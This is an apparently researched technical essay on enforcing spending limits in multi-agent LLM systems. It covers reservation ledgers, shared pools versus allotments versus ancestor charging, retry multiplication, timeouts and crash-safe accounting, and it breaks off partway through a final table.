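where s_j is the amount the run has already used, q_j the total of open reservations, r_j the new reservation and B_j the limit. The example call would reserve 52 cents, 78,000 tokens, one call and perhaps two minutes, if the software stops waiting after two minutes. Agent Contracts, a framework that Khan tested alongside his own, has separate limits of this kind for tokens, dollars and calls.

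A limit on money, tokens, calls or time can't replace the others because the conversion rates between them vary too much. A dollar buys 125,000 uncached input tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's more expensive model, and 10 million on Haiku 5.5 if the prompts are short enough. If a parent agent gives a child a token limit based on Haiku's prices and the child then uses Fable, the same tokens cost 80 times as much. A money limit prevents this overspending. It may not stop an agent stuck in a loop of very cheap calls, or one that calls a model on the organisation's own machines, which produces no bill. Limits on calls and time work in both cases.

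Some charges depend directly on time. Anthropic bills $0.08 per hour for running an agent on its hosted service, in addition to the tokens. Caps on time also need to distinguish agent time from elapsed time. Four subagents that work in parallel for ten minutes use forty minutes of agent time, but only ten minutes of the time allowed before the run's deadline. Agent time adds up across subagents, as spending does, while all of them can share the same deadline.

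A run ends when it reaches any one of its limits, so each added limit is another way for it to stop early. A sensible way to set them is to make the money limit equal to what the task is worth and the others high enough that only a faulty run would reach them.

### From tokens to computation

An organisation may also want to limit computation itself, particularly on its own machines. The usual measure is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it processes, because each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. Some models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those count as active.

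For a model with 70 billion active parameters, the rule gives 140 billion FLOP per token. The example call has 5,000 new tokens (uncached input plus output), which comes to 7 × 10^14 FLOP. This excludes the 60,000 cached tokens because the server has already processed them. Including them would make the figure 13 times too high.

The rule also leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. In the standard design, a token with L tokens before it needs about

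4 × layers × L × width

additional FLOP, where the width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention matches the rule's 140 billion FLOP once about 53,000 tokens precede the new one. At 100,000 tokens, the true total is nearly three times what the rule predicts. Agents often work with prompts of that length, so the rule can seriously underestimate their computation, although many newer models use cheaper forms of attention.

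FLOP are also a poor guide to cost. The rule counts input and output tokens equally, although an output token costs about five times as much. Outsiders often can't apply the rule to commercial models, because many providers don't publish the number of active parameters. An organisation that runs its own models knows that number, but it can also measure processor time directly, which is what its hardware budget pays for.

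## Charging a subagent's calls to the root budget

A reservation keeps a single call within a balance. When agents create other agents, the software must also determine whose balance the call draws on. Three designs are common: all agents draw on one pool, a parent moves part of its budget to a child, or each call counts against the agent that makes it and all its ancestors. Any of them can hold a run to its root budget, but they differ in how much money they leave unused and how well they protect branches from one another.

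### One pool for the whole tree

In the simplest design, the ledger has one balance for the whole run. Before a call that can cost at most x, an agent reserves x from that balance:

```
reserve(x):
    in one step:
        if x < 0 or free < x: refuse the call
        free = free − x
        reserved = reserved + x

settle(x, charge):
    in one step:
        reserved = reserved − x
        spent = spent + charge
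        free = free + (x − charge)
```

"In one step" means no other agent can read or change the balance between the test and the subtraction. The free, reserved and spent amounts always add up to the root budget. As with a single agent, the cap holds if no charge exceeds its reservation, whatever the shape of the tree.

Databases have used this technique, called the escrow method, for decades. Patrick O'Neil published it in 1986. Suppose a shop has 100 items in stock and a customer is buying 30. The database sets those 30 aside and lets other sales reserve from the remaining 70 before the first sale goes through. If it locked the stock figure instead, every other sale would have to wait. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, a preprint by Zhu and Wang (2026), bases its scheme for agent budgets on this method.

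A model call can take a minute, so agents have to work one at a time if the software locks the balance for the whole call. Locking it only while reserving and settling delays them very little. In Khan's library, which runs inside a single program, a budget operation takes less than 200 nanoseconds. A ledger on another machine would be slower, but still fast compared with a model call.

### When parallel children read the same balance

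Software that checks the balance, makes the call and then subtracts the cost is open to the race described earlier. In Khan's reproduction, three subagents start together with a shared budget of 0.060 cents, and each makes one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 costing 0.023 cents. The first subagent reads a balance of 0.060 cents and sends its request. While it waits for the reply, the program runs the second subagent, which reads the same balance, and then the third. Together they spend 0.069 cents, 15% more than the budget. The race can occur even on a single processor if the program does other work while it waits for a reply.

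Khan compared this code with three versions that prevent the race. Two of them, one in Python and one in Rust, lock a shared pool and reserve 0.031 cents before each call. The third, also in Rust, divides the budget into three equal allotments, and Khan ran it with two budgets.

| Version | Budget (cents) | Subagents that made a call | Spent (cents) | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked pool, Python | 0.060 | 3 of 3 | 0.069 | 30 of 30 |
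| Locked pool, Python | 0.060 | 1 of 3 | 0.023 | 0 of 30 |
| Locked pool, Rust | 0.060 | 1 of 3 | 0.001 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allotments, Rust | 0.060 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allotments, Rust | 0.100 | 3 of 3 | 0.069 | 0 of 30 |

As in Khan's comparison of reservation with other setups, the 30 trials in each row are nearly identical, so they don't measure how often the race occurs in practice. The locked Rust version also used a much shorter prompt, and three calls at 0.001 cents each could not have exceeded the budget even without a lock. The useful result in that row is that the lock let only one subagent through.

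When Khan varied the budget, the unlocked code overspent only if the budget was below 0.069 cents. A developer who tests such code with a larger budget will therefore miss the problem. The ledger may not reveal it afterwards either. Zhu and Wang describe two copies of a ledger that each read a balance of 1, subtract 1 and write 0. The final balance looks correct, although the agents have spent 2.

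Khan's Rust version further protects each allotment by making it a value that code cannot copy and can hand over only once. If a program tries to give the same budget to two subagents, the compiler rejects the program before it can run. Khan translated the faulty code into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. This prevents a common mistake, although the resulting cap is no tighter than that of a correctly locked Python counter. The protection covers only one program, and none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

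A lock doesn't determine which agents get the money. When Khan ran four subagents on one pool of 5 cents, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because some asked sooner or more often. With a pool, an agent stuck in a loop can use up the money that the rest of the tree needs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a report of a four-agent research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. A root budget would have limited that loss, but if all four agents had shared it, the two in the loop would probably have left nothing for the other two.

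### Moving an allotment to a child

In the second design, each agent has its own balance, and a parent gives up whatever its child receives:

```
delegate(parent, child, x):
    in one step:
        if x ≤ 0 or free[parent] < x: refuse
        free[parent] = free[parent] − x
        free[child] = free[child] + x

close(child):
    in one step:
        free[parent] = free[parent] + free[child]
        free[child] = 0
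```

Agents reserve and settle as before, but each uses its own balance. The software should close a child only after the child's calls have settled and its own subagents have closed. Otherwise, later refunds would go to a balance that no agent uses. A call whose outcome is unknown keeps its reservation, and the child cannot return the reserved amount.

If the parent's and the child's balances are in separate databases, the software can't change both in one step. Zhu and Wang handle this by marking the allotment as in transit, so that neither agent can spend it. A single record then determines whether the transfer goes through. It starts as pending and can change only once, to accepted or cancelled.

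Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called contracts, has used allotments since its launch in 2015. Every step of a contract consumes gas, which the user pays for. A contract that calls another passes on some of its gas and gets back whatever the other doesn't use. Since 2016, a contract can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. The last 1/64 lets it finish its work even if the contract it called uses up everything. The rule also limits how deeply calls can nest, because only about one ten-millionth of the gas would remain after 1,024 levels.

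Budgeting is harder for agents than for Ethereum contracts for two reasons. Khan points out that the gas charged for each step of a contract is fixed in advance, while a provider calculates the price of a model call afterwards. Also, a contract waits while a contract it has called is running, so the two never spend at the same time, whereas an agent and its subagents can.

### Why the root budget bounds the tree

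For an agent A, let B_A be its budget and s_A the amount that A itself has spent or reserved. Let B_1 to B_k be the allotments of its children. The conservation rule is

s_A + B_1 + … + B_k ≤ B_A.

Let T_A be the total that A and its descendants have spent. If every agent obeys the rule, then T_A ≤ B_A for every agent. This follows by induction from the bottom of the tree up.

An agent without children has spent at most s_A, and the rule reduces to s_A ≤ B_A, so the claim holds. Now take an agent whose children all satisfy the claim, so that T_1 ≤ B_1 and so on up to T_k ≤ B_k. Then

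T_A ≤ s_A + T_1 + … + T_k ≤ s_A + B_1 + … + B_k ≤ B_A.

Moving up the tree one level at a time, the argument eventually reaches the root, whose budget therefore bounds the whole run.

The rule must hold throughout the run, and the algorithm above ensures this. An agent's free balance is B_A minus the left side of the rule, and no operation takes that balance below zero. When a child returns money, the child's allotment shrinks by the same amount.

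*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by four independent researchers, proves a version of this theorem. The system it describes examines the code that a task will affect and then chooses an arrangement of agents, or topology. The paper adds to the theory a check of the planned allotments before the first model call, so the system can reject an impossible plan before spending anything.

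The preprint's proof also shows how easy it is to overlook the parent's own spending. Its first attempt counts only the children's allotments and reaches a bound of s_A + B_A, which is too high. A second attempt adds the parent's spending. Without that term, an agent could pass on its whole budget and also spend it, so a chain of four agents with nominal budgets of $10 each could spend $40. The preprint's own example has this gap. Its coordinator has 30 steps and 100 tool calls and allots all of them to its three subagents, which satisfies the full rule only if the coordinator uses none itself.

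Talluri and colleagues assume that the cost of every tool call is known in advance. If costs vary, their theorem guarantees only that average spending stays within the budget, and they add a bound on the probability of exceeding it. For an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens, and with their figures of 50 steps and up to 6,000 tokens per step, the upper bound on the chance of a 10% overrun is 89%, which is too high to be useful. The bound is small only for much larger overruns, such as spending double the budget. Reservations make both the assumption and the bound unnecessary, because s_A includes the most that each open call can cost.

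But the software has to make those reservations. Before each step, the preprint's algorithm checks only whether the agent has already reached a limit, so an agent with 1,000 tokens left can still make a call that uses 50,000. The experiments probably didn't expose this problem, because they checked budget compliance on only five short pipelines that averaged about 6,000 tokens each. They mainly tested the choice of topology, where wrong choices fell from 30.1% to 8.2%.

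A rule about the sum of budgets must also forbid negative allotments. Concordat, a library that controls which tools an agent can use at each point in a conversation, subtracts a child's allotment from the parent's budget. Its developer reports that version 0.0.3 accepted negative allotments (Sikaroudi, 2026, *Concordat*). A parent with $10 could give a child −$5 and have $15 to spend. The two balances would still add up to $10, so checking the total would not reveal the error. The proof fails here because it assumes that a child spends no more than its allotment, which is impossible when the allotment is negative, since the least a child can spend is zero.

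Version 0.0.4 fixed this bug and a second one that let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Concordat also prevents a parent with a limit on some resource from creating a child with no limit on it. Sikaroudi's experiments tested a different rule, that an airline agent must get a customer's consent before changing a booking. With GPT-4.1, a standard agent broke this rule in 13 of 50 tasks and the Concordat agent broke it in none, but the budget code has no comparable test.

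### A ten-dollar run

Suppose a coordinator receives a root budget of $10.00. It moves $3.00 each to subagents A, B and C and keeps $1.00. A then creates subagent A1 and moves $1.00 to it. The coordinator spends $0.60, A spends $1.50, A1 $0.80, B $1.40 and C $2.90. Afterwards A1, A and C return their unspent money, while B stays open.

| After this step | Coordinator | A | A1 | B | C | Spent | Total |
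|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run starts | 10.00 | – | – | – | – | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Coordinator creates A, B and C | 1.00 | 3.00 | – | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| A creates A1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| All calls settle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 7.20 | 10.00 |
| A1 returns $0.20 to A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 7.20 | 10.00 |
| A returns $0.70 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 7.20 | 10.00 |
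| C returns $0.10 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 7.20 | 10.00 |

Every row adds up to $10.00. The conservation rule holds for both agents that have children. Before any returns, the coordinator's spending and allotments come to $0.60 + $9.00 = $9.60 out of $10.00, and A's come to $1.50 + $1.00 = $2.50 out of $3.00.

At the end, $2.80 of the budget is unspent, but the coordinator can use only $1.20 of it because B still holds $1.60. If the coordinator needs $2.00 to combine the results, it has to wait for B or request some of B's money back. With a shared pool, the whole $2.80 would be available immediately.

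C, by contrast, had only 10 cents left and could not have reserved the 52 cents needed for the Opus 5.5 call described earlier. The coordinator had 40 cents of its own, so it could not have covered the 42-cent difference until A returned its money.

### How large to make each allotment

The coordinator in this run gave A, B and C equal amounts, although C needed about twice as much as B. Ye and Tan, two independent researchers, describe three ways to divide a budget. A coordinator can give every child the same amount, allocate money in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each task, or let the children submit requests and cap what each can receive. For the proportional method, the allotment of child j is

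b_j = (w_j / sum of all w) × (B − reserve),

where w_j is the estimated difficulty of its task. They suggest a reserve of 10% to 15% of the budget.

With a reserve of $1.00 and weights of 2, 1 and 2, the children in the example would receive $3.60, $1.80 and $3.60. B would then hold only 40 cents it didn't need, instead of $1.60. But a coordinator rarely knows the right weights. Bai and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' predicted and actual token use. Smaller allotments with top-ups rely less on forecasts. A child starts with enough money for a few calls and asks for more when it runs low.

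The reserve also has to be large enough for a call. Ethereum's 1/64 would leave the coordinator about 16 cents out of $10, too little to reserve the 52-cent call. The fraction also works poorly with several children, because if the first took its maximum of $9.84, the second could receive at most 15 cents. A reserve of 10% to 15% would leave $1.00 to $1.50, enough for the coordinator to make one or two such calls to read the children's reports and write an answer.

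When a child finishes, Ye and Tan return its unused money to a common pool. They calculate the available money as the reserve plus whatever the finished agents did not use. In the ten-dollar run this gives $1.00 + $0.70 + $0.10 = $1.80, but only $1.20 is available because the coordinator has already spent $0.60 of the reserve. The formula is correct only if the software also reduces the reserve as the coordinator spends.

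Ye and Tan tested their framework on 50 research topics. Three agents worked one after another with a joint limit of 100,000 tokens. The test found no violations of the conservation law, meaning that the sum of the agents' allotments never exceeded the joint limit. In one run, however, an agent with an allotment of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. If the other two agents had then used the 60,000 tokens allotted to them, the run would have used 116,000.

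Ye and Tan say such overruns happen because a call's token use is unknown until it ends, and conclude that a contract cannot stop a single call from using too many tokens. A reservation can prevent this if the provider enforces the output limit. In a later test of Agent Contracts, the software checked the budget before each call, and Khan found no overruns.

The framework's best-known result, a 90% reduction in tokens, must have come from allowing fewer rounds and telling the agents about their budget, not from the token limit. In that experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it. The limited pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular updates on its budget, while the other pair had no token limit and up to six rounds. The limited pair averaged 3,461 tokens over 70 problems. Given the variance that Ye and Tan report, no limited run can have used more than about 30,000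 tokens, so the token limit never stopped one.

### Charging every ancestor

In the third design, a child's limit doesn't reduce its parent's balance. The ledger has a limit and a counter for every agent, and each call increases the counters of the agent that makes it and of all its ancestors:

```
reserve(agent, x):
    in one step:
        if x < 0: refuse
        for each node n from agent up to the root:
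            if used[n] + x > limit[n]: refuse
        for each node n from agent up to the root:
            used[n] = used[n] + x

settle(agent, x, charge):
    in one step:
        for each node n from agent up to the root:
            used[n] = used[n] − (x − charge)
```

In the ten-dollar run, A1's 80 cents would count towards A1's limit of $1.00, A's limit of $3.00 and the coordinator's limit of $10.00. A's counter would reach $2.30 and the coordinator's $7.20. The root budget limits the whole run's spending because the root's counter includes every call.

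The children's limits can also add up to more than the parent's. The coordinator could give A, B and C limits of $5.00 each, and the run would still stop at $10.00. This leaves room for a branch that needs more than expected. But if A and B each spend $5.00, nothing is left for C, even though its own limit is $5.00.

Linux uses this design for control groups, which limit the memory and processor time of sets of programs and can contain other groups. When a program takes memory, the operating system adds the amount to the counter of the program's group, then to the counter of each group above it. If one of these groups is full, the system undoes the additions it has already made. Linux can make room in a full group by reclaiming memory or ending a program, but an agent's ledger cannot take money back from a provider.

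*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) treats each agent as a process, much as an operating system treats a program, and records each charge against the acting process and all its ancestors. It distinguishes a preliminary check from a reservation. The check rejects an operation that doesn't fit the remaining budget but sets nothing aside, so several agents can pass it and together exceed the budget. A reservation prevents this by setting the amount aside before the operation runs.

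Agent libOS counts model calls, tokens, bytes and processor time. Zhang notes that these counters do not measure money, so a developer who wants a dollar cap has to add prices. The system completed all 33 tasks in its main evaluation with no unauthorised effects, but those tasks tested permissions. The published results don't show how the budgets perform when many agents compete for them.

A much smaller Rust library does the same within a single program. According to its documentation, *Crate budget_context* on Docs.rs, a child budget can add tighter limits, and the library records every operation against each ancestor. It can also reserve several resources in one step. The documentation calls the library cooperative, meaning it restricts only code that consults it.

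*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, combines allotments with ancestor charges. It reserves a subagent's limits from the parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for everything the subagent spends. The ledger has to take these debits from the reserved amount. If it took $3 from the parent at the start and another $3 as the subagent spent its allotment, it would count each dollar twice. The cap would still hold, but the parent would lose the use of $3.

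### Choosing a design

| | One pool | Allotments | Charge to every ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a call changes | The common balance | Only the agent's own balance | The counters of the agent and all its ancestors |
| Can an agent spend without reaching the root's ledger? | No | Yes, up to its allotment | No |
| Money that sits unused | Open reservations | Open reservations and unused allotments | Open reservations, and money that the branch limits keep out of reach |
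| Protection for each branch | None | A guaranteed amount | Limits on the other branches |

In Khan's experiments, splitting a budget of 0.060 cents equally among three subagents left all of it unused, because each got 0.020 cents and a call needed a reservation of 0.031 cents. With the same budget, the locked pool let one subagent make its call. After that call settled at 0.023 cents, the pool had enough left for a second reservation, but the other two subagents had already given up. Software that makes agents wait for a settlement can therefore use more of the budget than software that refuses them immediately.

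In the test with four subagents and a shared budget of 5 cents, the subagents made 23 calls for 4.00 cents. Splitting the budget equally would have given each subagent 1.25 cents. Khan's software reserved slightly more than 1 cent per call in the single-agent version of this test. At that rate, each subagent could have made only two calls before its balance became too small, for a total of eight. The difference would shrink with larger budgets or with reservations closer to the actual cost of each call.

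Allotments let agents on different machines keep spending within the budget when the machines lose contact. Suppose instead that two disconnected machines share a balance that covers only one more call. Neither can tell whether the other has made that call, so they might both make it and exceed the budget, or both hold back and leave the money unused. Zhu and Wang prove that agents on both sides can safely continue only with money reserved exclusively for their own side before the machines lost contact. A machine that uses up its allotment still has to stop until it can reach the others.

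Charging every ancestor is probably the best default for most runs on one machine or in one data centre, where agents can always reach the ledger. It limits each branch without reserving money for agents that may never need it. A branch that has to finish should have a guaranteed allotment instead. A run can also use different designs at different levels. For example, if A and A1 shared a pool of $3.00, A could use A1's last 20 cents without waiting for A1 to close.

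### A child with two parents

So far, every subagent has had one parent, but work from several branches may come together in a single agent. Suppose B and C both send reports to a reviewer, R, and the coordinator has set aside $1.00 for the review. B and C each pass R a reference to this dollar. If R's software adds the two amounts, R can spend $2.00, although the coordinator set aside only $1.00.

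If B and C instead each give R a dollar from their own balances, R really has $2.00, because its parents have given up $2.00. The amounts alone don't distinguish the two cases, so the ledger also has to record where the money came from.

Zhu and Wang solve this by treating a budget as a set of individually numbered units. A budget of $10.00 consists of cents 1 to 1,000. If B gives R cents 801 to 900 and C gives R cents 901 to 1,000, R has 200 cents, but if both give R cents 901 to 1,000, R has only 100. The ledger lets R combine two allotments only if they have no units in common and belong to the same root budget. Both must also still be valid, since a parent may already have spent or returned the money. The ledger then removes the units from both parents in the same step that gives them to R. It can store ranges of numbers instead of every cent.

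Zhu and Wang tested their rules with a model checker, a program that checks every possible sequence of events in a small example, and with two processes that crashed at chosen moments. They did not test the rules with a live model provider or in a working product.

Having a single parent fund a subagent is often simpler. R can read the reports of both B and C while drawing its whole budget from the coordinator, because an agent can use another agent's results without drawing on its budget.

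Charging every ancestor can instead count the same call twice. R has two chains of ancestors, one through B and one through C, and both end at the coordinator. If the software follows each chain separately, a call that costs $1.00 adds $2.00 to the coordinator's counter, and the run stops too early. The ledger should first list R's distinct ancestors and then charge each one once.

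## Retries, lost replies and late charges

Every call in the ten-dollar run ended with a known charge. In practice, some calls fail, and software usually retries them, which can cost more money. If a reply never arrives, the software can't determine whether the first attempt cost anything.

### How retries multiply

Retries are common because they usually work. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the example of a service that answers 99% of requests. One retry raises the success rate to 99.99%, because both attempts fail only once in 10,000 requests. This assumes that the failures are independent, but during an outage all the attempts tend to fail together.

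The cost rises quickly when several layers of software retry the same request. A subagent's call may involve four of them. The parent agent can replace a subagent that fails, the subagent's loop can repeat a failed step, the client library can resend the request, and so can a gateway, a service that stands between the agents and the provider. If each of L layers makes up to a attempts, every attempt at one layer can cause a attempts at the next. One request can then become

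a^L

requests to the provider. Three attempts at each of four layers give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If each attempt cost 6.9 cents, like the Opus 5.5 call priced earlier, the total would be $5.59. Even that leaves out some spending, because a replacement subagent also repeats the steps that had already succeeded.

A limit of three retries allows four attempts. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes three layers that each retry three times, so one user action can cause 4³ = 64 attempts on a database. Three attempts per layer is also realistic, since it is the default in one of AWS's client libraries, according to AWS's *Retries and Timeouts*. A developer who sets the maximum to zero still gets three attempts.

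Retries can also prolong the failure that caused them. In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry those a second later on top of the normal traffic, so the server then receives 10,200 and rejects 200. An agent can cause the same problem for itself on a smaller scale. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes one that reaches its rate limit, retries, and uses up the rest of the user's token allowance without finishing any work.

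### Limiting retries

The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which the software waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. It also varies each wait at random so that clients that failed together don't all retry at once. AWS's *Retry behavior* explains that the AWS libraries wait longer after a rate-limit error than after a network timeout.

Backoff spreads attempts over time but doesn't reduce the number a fixed limit allows, so it doesn't lower the worst-case bill. It can raise that bill if the wait outlasts the five-minute cache, because the next attempt at the 6.9-cent call then costs 35.7 cents.

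A retry budget limits the total number of retries across many requests. Google suggests allowing a process perhaps 60 retries a minute and letting any request that needs another retry fail. Slides from a 2018 talk, published by USENIX, propose that retries make up at most 10% of outgoing requests. Total traffic is then at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times what it would be without retries. Four layers that all follow this rule multiply traffic by at most 1.11⁴, which is about 1.5, compared with 81 in the earlier example. The AWS libraries use a pool of credits that retries drain and successes refill, so they can retry isolated failures but soon run out of credits during a long outage.

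Retrying at only one layer is simpler still. An older edition of AWS's design guidance, *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022), says services lower in the stack can retry once or not at all and leave further retries to the layers above. The rule on tianpan.co allows two or three retries across the whole stack, so if the client library uses them all, the gateway and the agent loop get none.

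Under a spending cap, retries are best handled by a layer that can make a new reservation before every attempt, which an ordinary client library can't do. According to AWS, its clients automatically retry when a reply takes too long or the server closes the connection before responding. In both cases the first attempt may already have cost money. If the library resends a request without a new reservation, the original one has to cover every attempt. For the Opus 5.5 call, that would mean reserving $1.56 for three attempts instead of 52 cents for one. Developers can avoid this by limiting the library to one attempt and retrying in the software that keeps the ledger.

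That software also has to distinguish errors that are worth retrying from those that aren't. Google recommends separate codes for temporary and permanent failures. A refusal because the budget has run out is usually permanent, and an agent that retries it wastes time. But if other calls are still open, settling them may release enough money, so the refusal should indicate whether waiting could help.

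Retries also need a common deadline. Google describes a server that has 30 seconds to handle a request and spends 7 before calling a second server, which gets the remaining 23. If the second server spends 4 seconds before calling a third, the third gets 19. Without a common deadline, a subagent may keep spending on work that its parent has stopped waiting for.

Some systems send a second copy of a slow request to another server, use whichever reply comes first and cancel the other request. With paid model calls, both copies need a reservation, because a cancelled request may still be charged.

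### Which failed calls cost money

Whether a failed call costs anything depends on how far it got and on the provider's billing rules. The ledger therefore needs a rule for each way a call can end.

| What the software sees | What may have happened | What the ledger should do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own records show that it never sent the request | Nothing | Release the reservation |
| The provider returns an error | The provider may have rejected the request at once or failed partway through | Release only if the provider's billing rules make that error free |
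| A complete reply arrives with usage figures | The provider did the work | Settle at the reported charge |
| The reply breaks off, or the caller cancels it | The provider processed the input and generated some output | Hold the reservation until a usage figure arrives |
| No reply arrives before the timeout | Anything from no work to a complete answer | Hold the reservation |

Zhu and Wang write that cancelling a stream, the fourth case, does not prove that the charge was zero. This is easy to get wrong because cancelling feels like calling off the purchase. They also warn that if a provider's usage reports can omit cancelled streams, a cap based on those reports limits reported usage, not the invoice.

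Developers who can't find a provider's rule can test it by cancelling a few large requests under a separate access key and waiting for the bill. The result holds only for that provider and that kind of request.

### The life of a charge

A ledger that has to survive crashes must record each step before the next one begins. Zhu and Wang's protocol uses the following order:

1. In one database transaction, the software reserves the maximum charge and stores the request, marked as not yet sendable.
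2. In a second transaction, it moves the reservation into quarantine, marks the request as sendable and signs a permit for it.
3. It sends the request through a gateway, which checks the permit before accepting it.
4. When a receipt arrives, a third transaction records the actual charge and releases the rest of the reservation.

Every open call is therefore in quarantine from just before the software sends it, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the software crashes between steps 1 and 2, the stored record is proof that the request never left, and the software can release the money on restart. If it crashes after step 2, the request may have left, so the money stays in quarantine.

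Zhu and Wang record each request before sending it, which can lock up money for requests that are never sent. They accept this because, if the request were sent first, a crash before it was recorded would leave a real charge with no reservation behind it.

They are also why the ledger should list reserved and quarantined money separately, even though agents can't spend either. Releasing all pending reservations after a crash would be correct only for requests that were never sent, and a clean-up program couldn't identify those requests if the ledger used a single category.

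A quarantined amount can leave quarantine in three ways. The software can settle it with a receipt, release it on proof that the call never took effect and never will, or write it off. A written-off amount, which Zhu and Wang call forfeited, never becomes available again, even if a receipt later shows that the call cost less.

### Why a timeout is not proof

Suppose B, which still had money at the end of the ten-dollar run, reserves 40 cents for another call but receives no reply. The provider later reports a charge of 35 cents.

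| After this step | Coordinator | B | Quarantined | Spent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 7.20 | 10.00 |
| The call times out | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 7.20 | 10.00 |
| The charge arrives | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 7.55 | 10.00 |

While the call is in doubt, the agents have $2.40 available. After settlement they have $2.45, because the call cost 5 cents less than the amount reserved for it.

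Now suppose the software refunds the 40 cents at the timeout. The agents then have $2.80 available and spend all of it, so the ledger shows $10.00 spent. Then the late charge arrives and brings the total to $10.35. The budget was divided correctly throughout, and the only error was treating the missing reply as a failure.

Repeated refunds can cause much more overspending. Suppose each of B's calls reaches the provider, costs 35 cents and times out. The ledger refunds 40 cents every time, so the balance never falls. After 81 attempts, the provider has charged $28.35, but the ledger still shows $2.80 available. The budget no longer limits spending at a time when retries are most likely.

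When a request times out, it may have been lost before reaching the provider, or the provider may have done the work and the reply may be late. A refund is correct only in the first case. However long the timeout is, the software has the same information in both cases, so it can't determine whether to refund the charge.

Asking the gateway whether it has received the request is also not enough, because a request it hasn't received may still be on its way. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a release after step 2 requires the gateway to certify that it never accepted the request and to put up a fence, which blocks the request from being accepted later. Each allotment has a generation number, and after the fence goes up, the gateway rejects any new request with an old number. It still reports the outcome of requests it had accepted earlier, because a fence can't cancel those.

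### What idempotency keys can do

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. If the receiver has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the stored result instead of doing the work again. A retry then costs nothing extra, and the sender can use it to learn the outcome of the earlier attempt.

This covers only failures between the agent and the service that stores the key. If the organisation's own gateway stores replies, an agent that crashes before reading a reply can ask again and receive the stored copy without a second model call. But if the reply is lost between the provider and the gateway, the gateway has nothing to return, and a retry is safe only if the provider itself recognises the key. A retry sent to a different provider gets no protection, because that provider has no record of the key.

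Every layer also has to use the same key. Zhu and Wang describe a gateway that recognises repeats by one identifier while the ledger assigns a new one to each retry. Each component works correctly by itself, but together they can count one purchase as two or two as one. Their protocol calculates the key from the root budget, the allotment, the operation, the receiver and the content of the request, so the agent can't choose it. The gateway rejects a known key if its request has changed.

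Two subagents can send different requests, each with a valid key, and both spend the same last dollar, because a valid key doesn't guarantee that there is money for the request. The ledger still needs reservations to prevent this.

Receipts need the same care because the network can deliver them twice. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an operation reserves $10.00 and three calls, and the receipt reports $7.30 and one call. The ledger returns the unused $2.70 and two calls. If the same receipt arrives again, the ledger changes nothing. If a different receipt for the same operation reports $8.20, the ledger rejects it as a conflict, and someone has to investigate.

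### What Zhu and Wang guarantee

Zhu and Wang keep two kinds of account. The ledger equation covers the budget itself:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued

The accounting applies separately to each resource, such as dollars or calls. Money in transit has left one agent's database but has not yet reached another's. Forfeited money has its own entry so that written-off amounts aren't mistaken for unspent money.

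But a ledger can add up perfectly while the provider charges for calls that nobody entered. The other guarantee therefore concerns what Zhu and Wang call external effects, meaning paid calls, purchases, messages and other actions outside the system. Every effect that goes through the gateway must correspond to exactly one reservation, and at every moment

actual charges of settled calls + maximum charges of calls in doubt or written off ≤ issued.

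While B's call is in doubt, the left side is $7.20 + $0.40 = $7.60. The proof uses the numbered units described earlier. Each cent is in exactly one category at a time, and every settled charge and every call in doubt has its own cents. No cent is counted twice, so the sum can't exceed the number of cents issued. The bound holds after every step, including one followed by a crash.

For each of four conditions, Zhu and Wang show that a budget of a single unit can be exceeded without it, even if the other three hold:

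- Only one agent may own each unit. Otherwise two agents can reserve it under different keys.
- One reservation may cover only one effect. Otherwise the receiver can carry out two purchases under one key.
- Receipts must report the whole charge. Otherwise the ledger can record zero for a call that cost one unit.
- The fence must go up before anyone reuses the money. Otherwise the gateway can accept the old request after a new one has spent the same unit.

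The operator can satisfy the first and last of these with its own software. The other two are harder to rely on because they depend on the service that receives the payment.

The proof rests on nine assumptions. Some describe sound engineering: records that nobody can forge, database transactions that survive a crash, decisions that can't change once made, and connecting software that preserves every identifier. Others place heavier demands on the services outside the system. The gateway must recognise every form of the same request, enforce the maximum charge, reject outdated requests and give truthful, complete answers about outcomes. Agents must also be unable to bypass the gateway, for instance with their own cloud password. The model covers crashes, lost messages and malicious agents, but not a corrupted ledger or gateway.

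Zhu and Wang sort receivers into three levels according to how much they support:

| Receiver | What happens after a lost reply | What the ledger can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Answers queries about past requests and enforces fences | The software can find out the outcome and settle or release | A bound on external charges |
| Provides receipts but can't confirm that a call had no effect | The money may stay locked for good | The ledger never reuses money in doubt, but may never release it |
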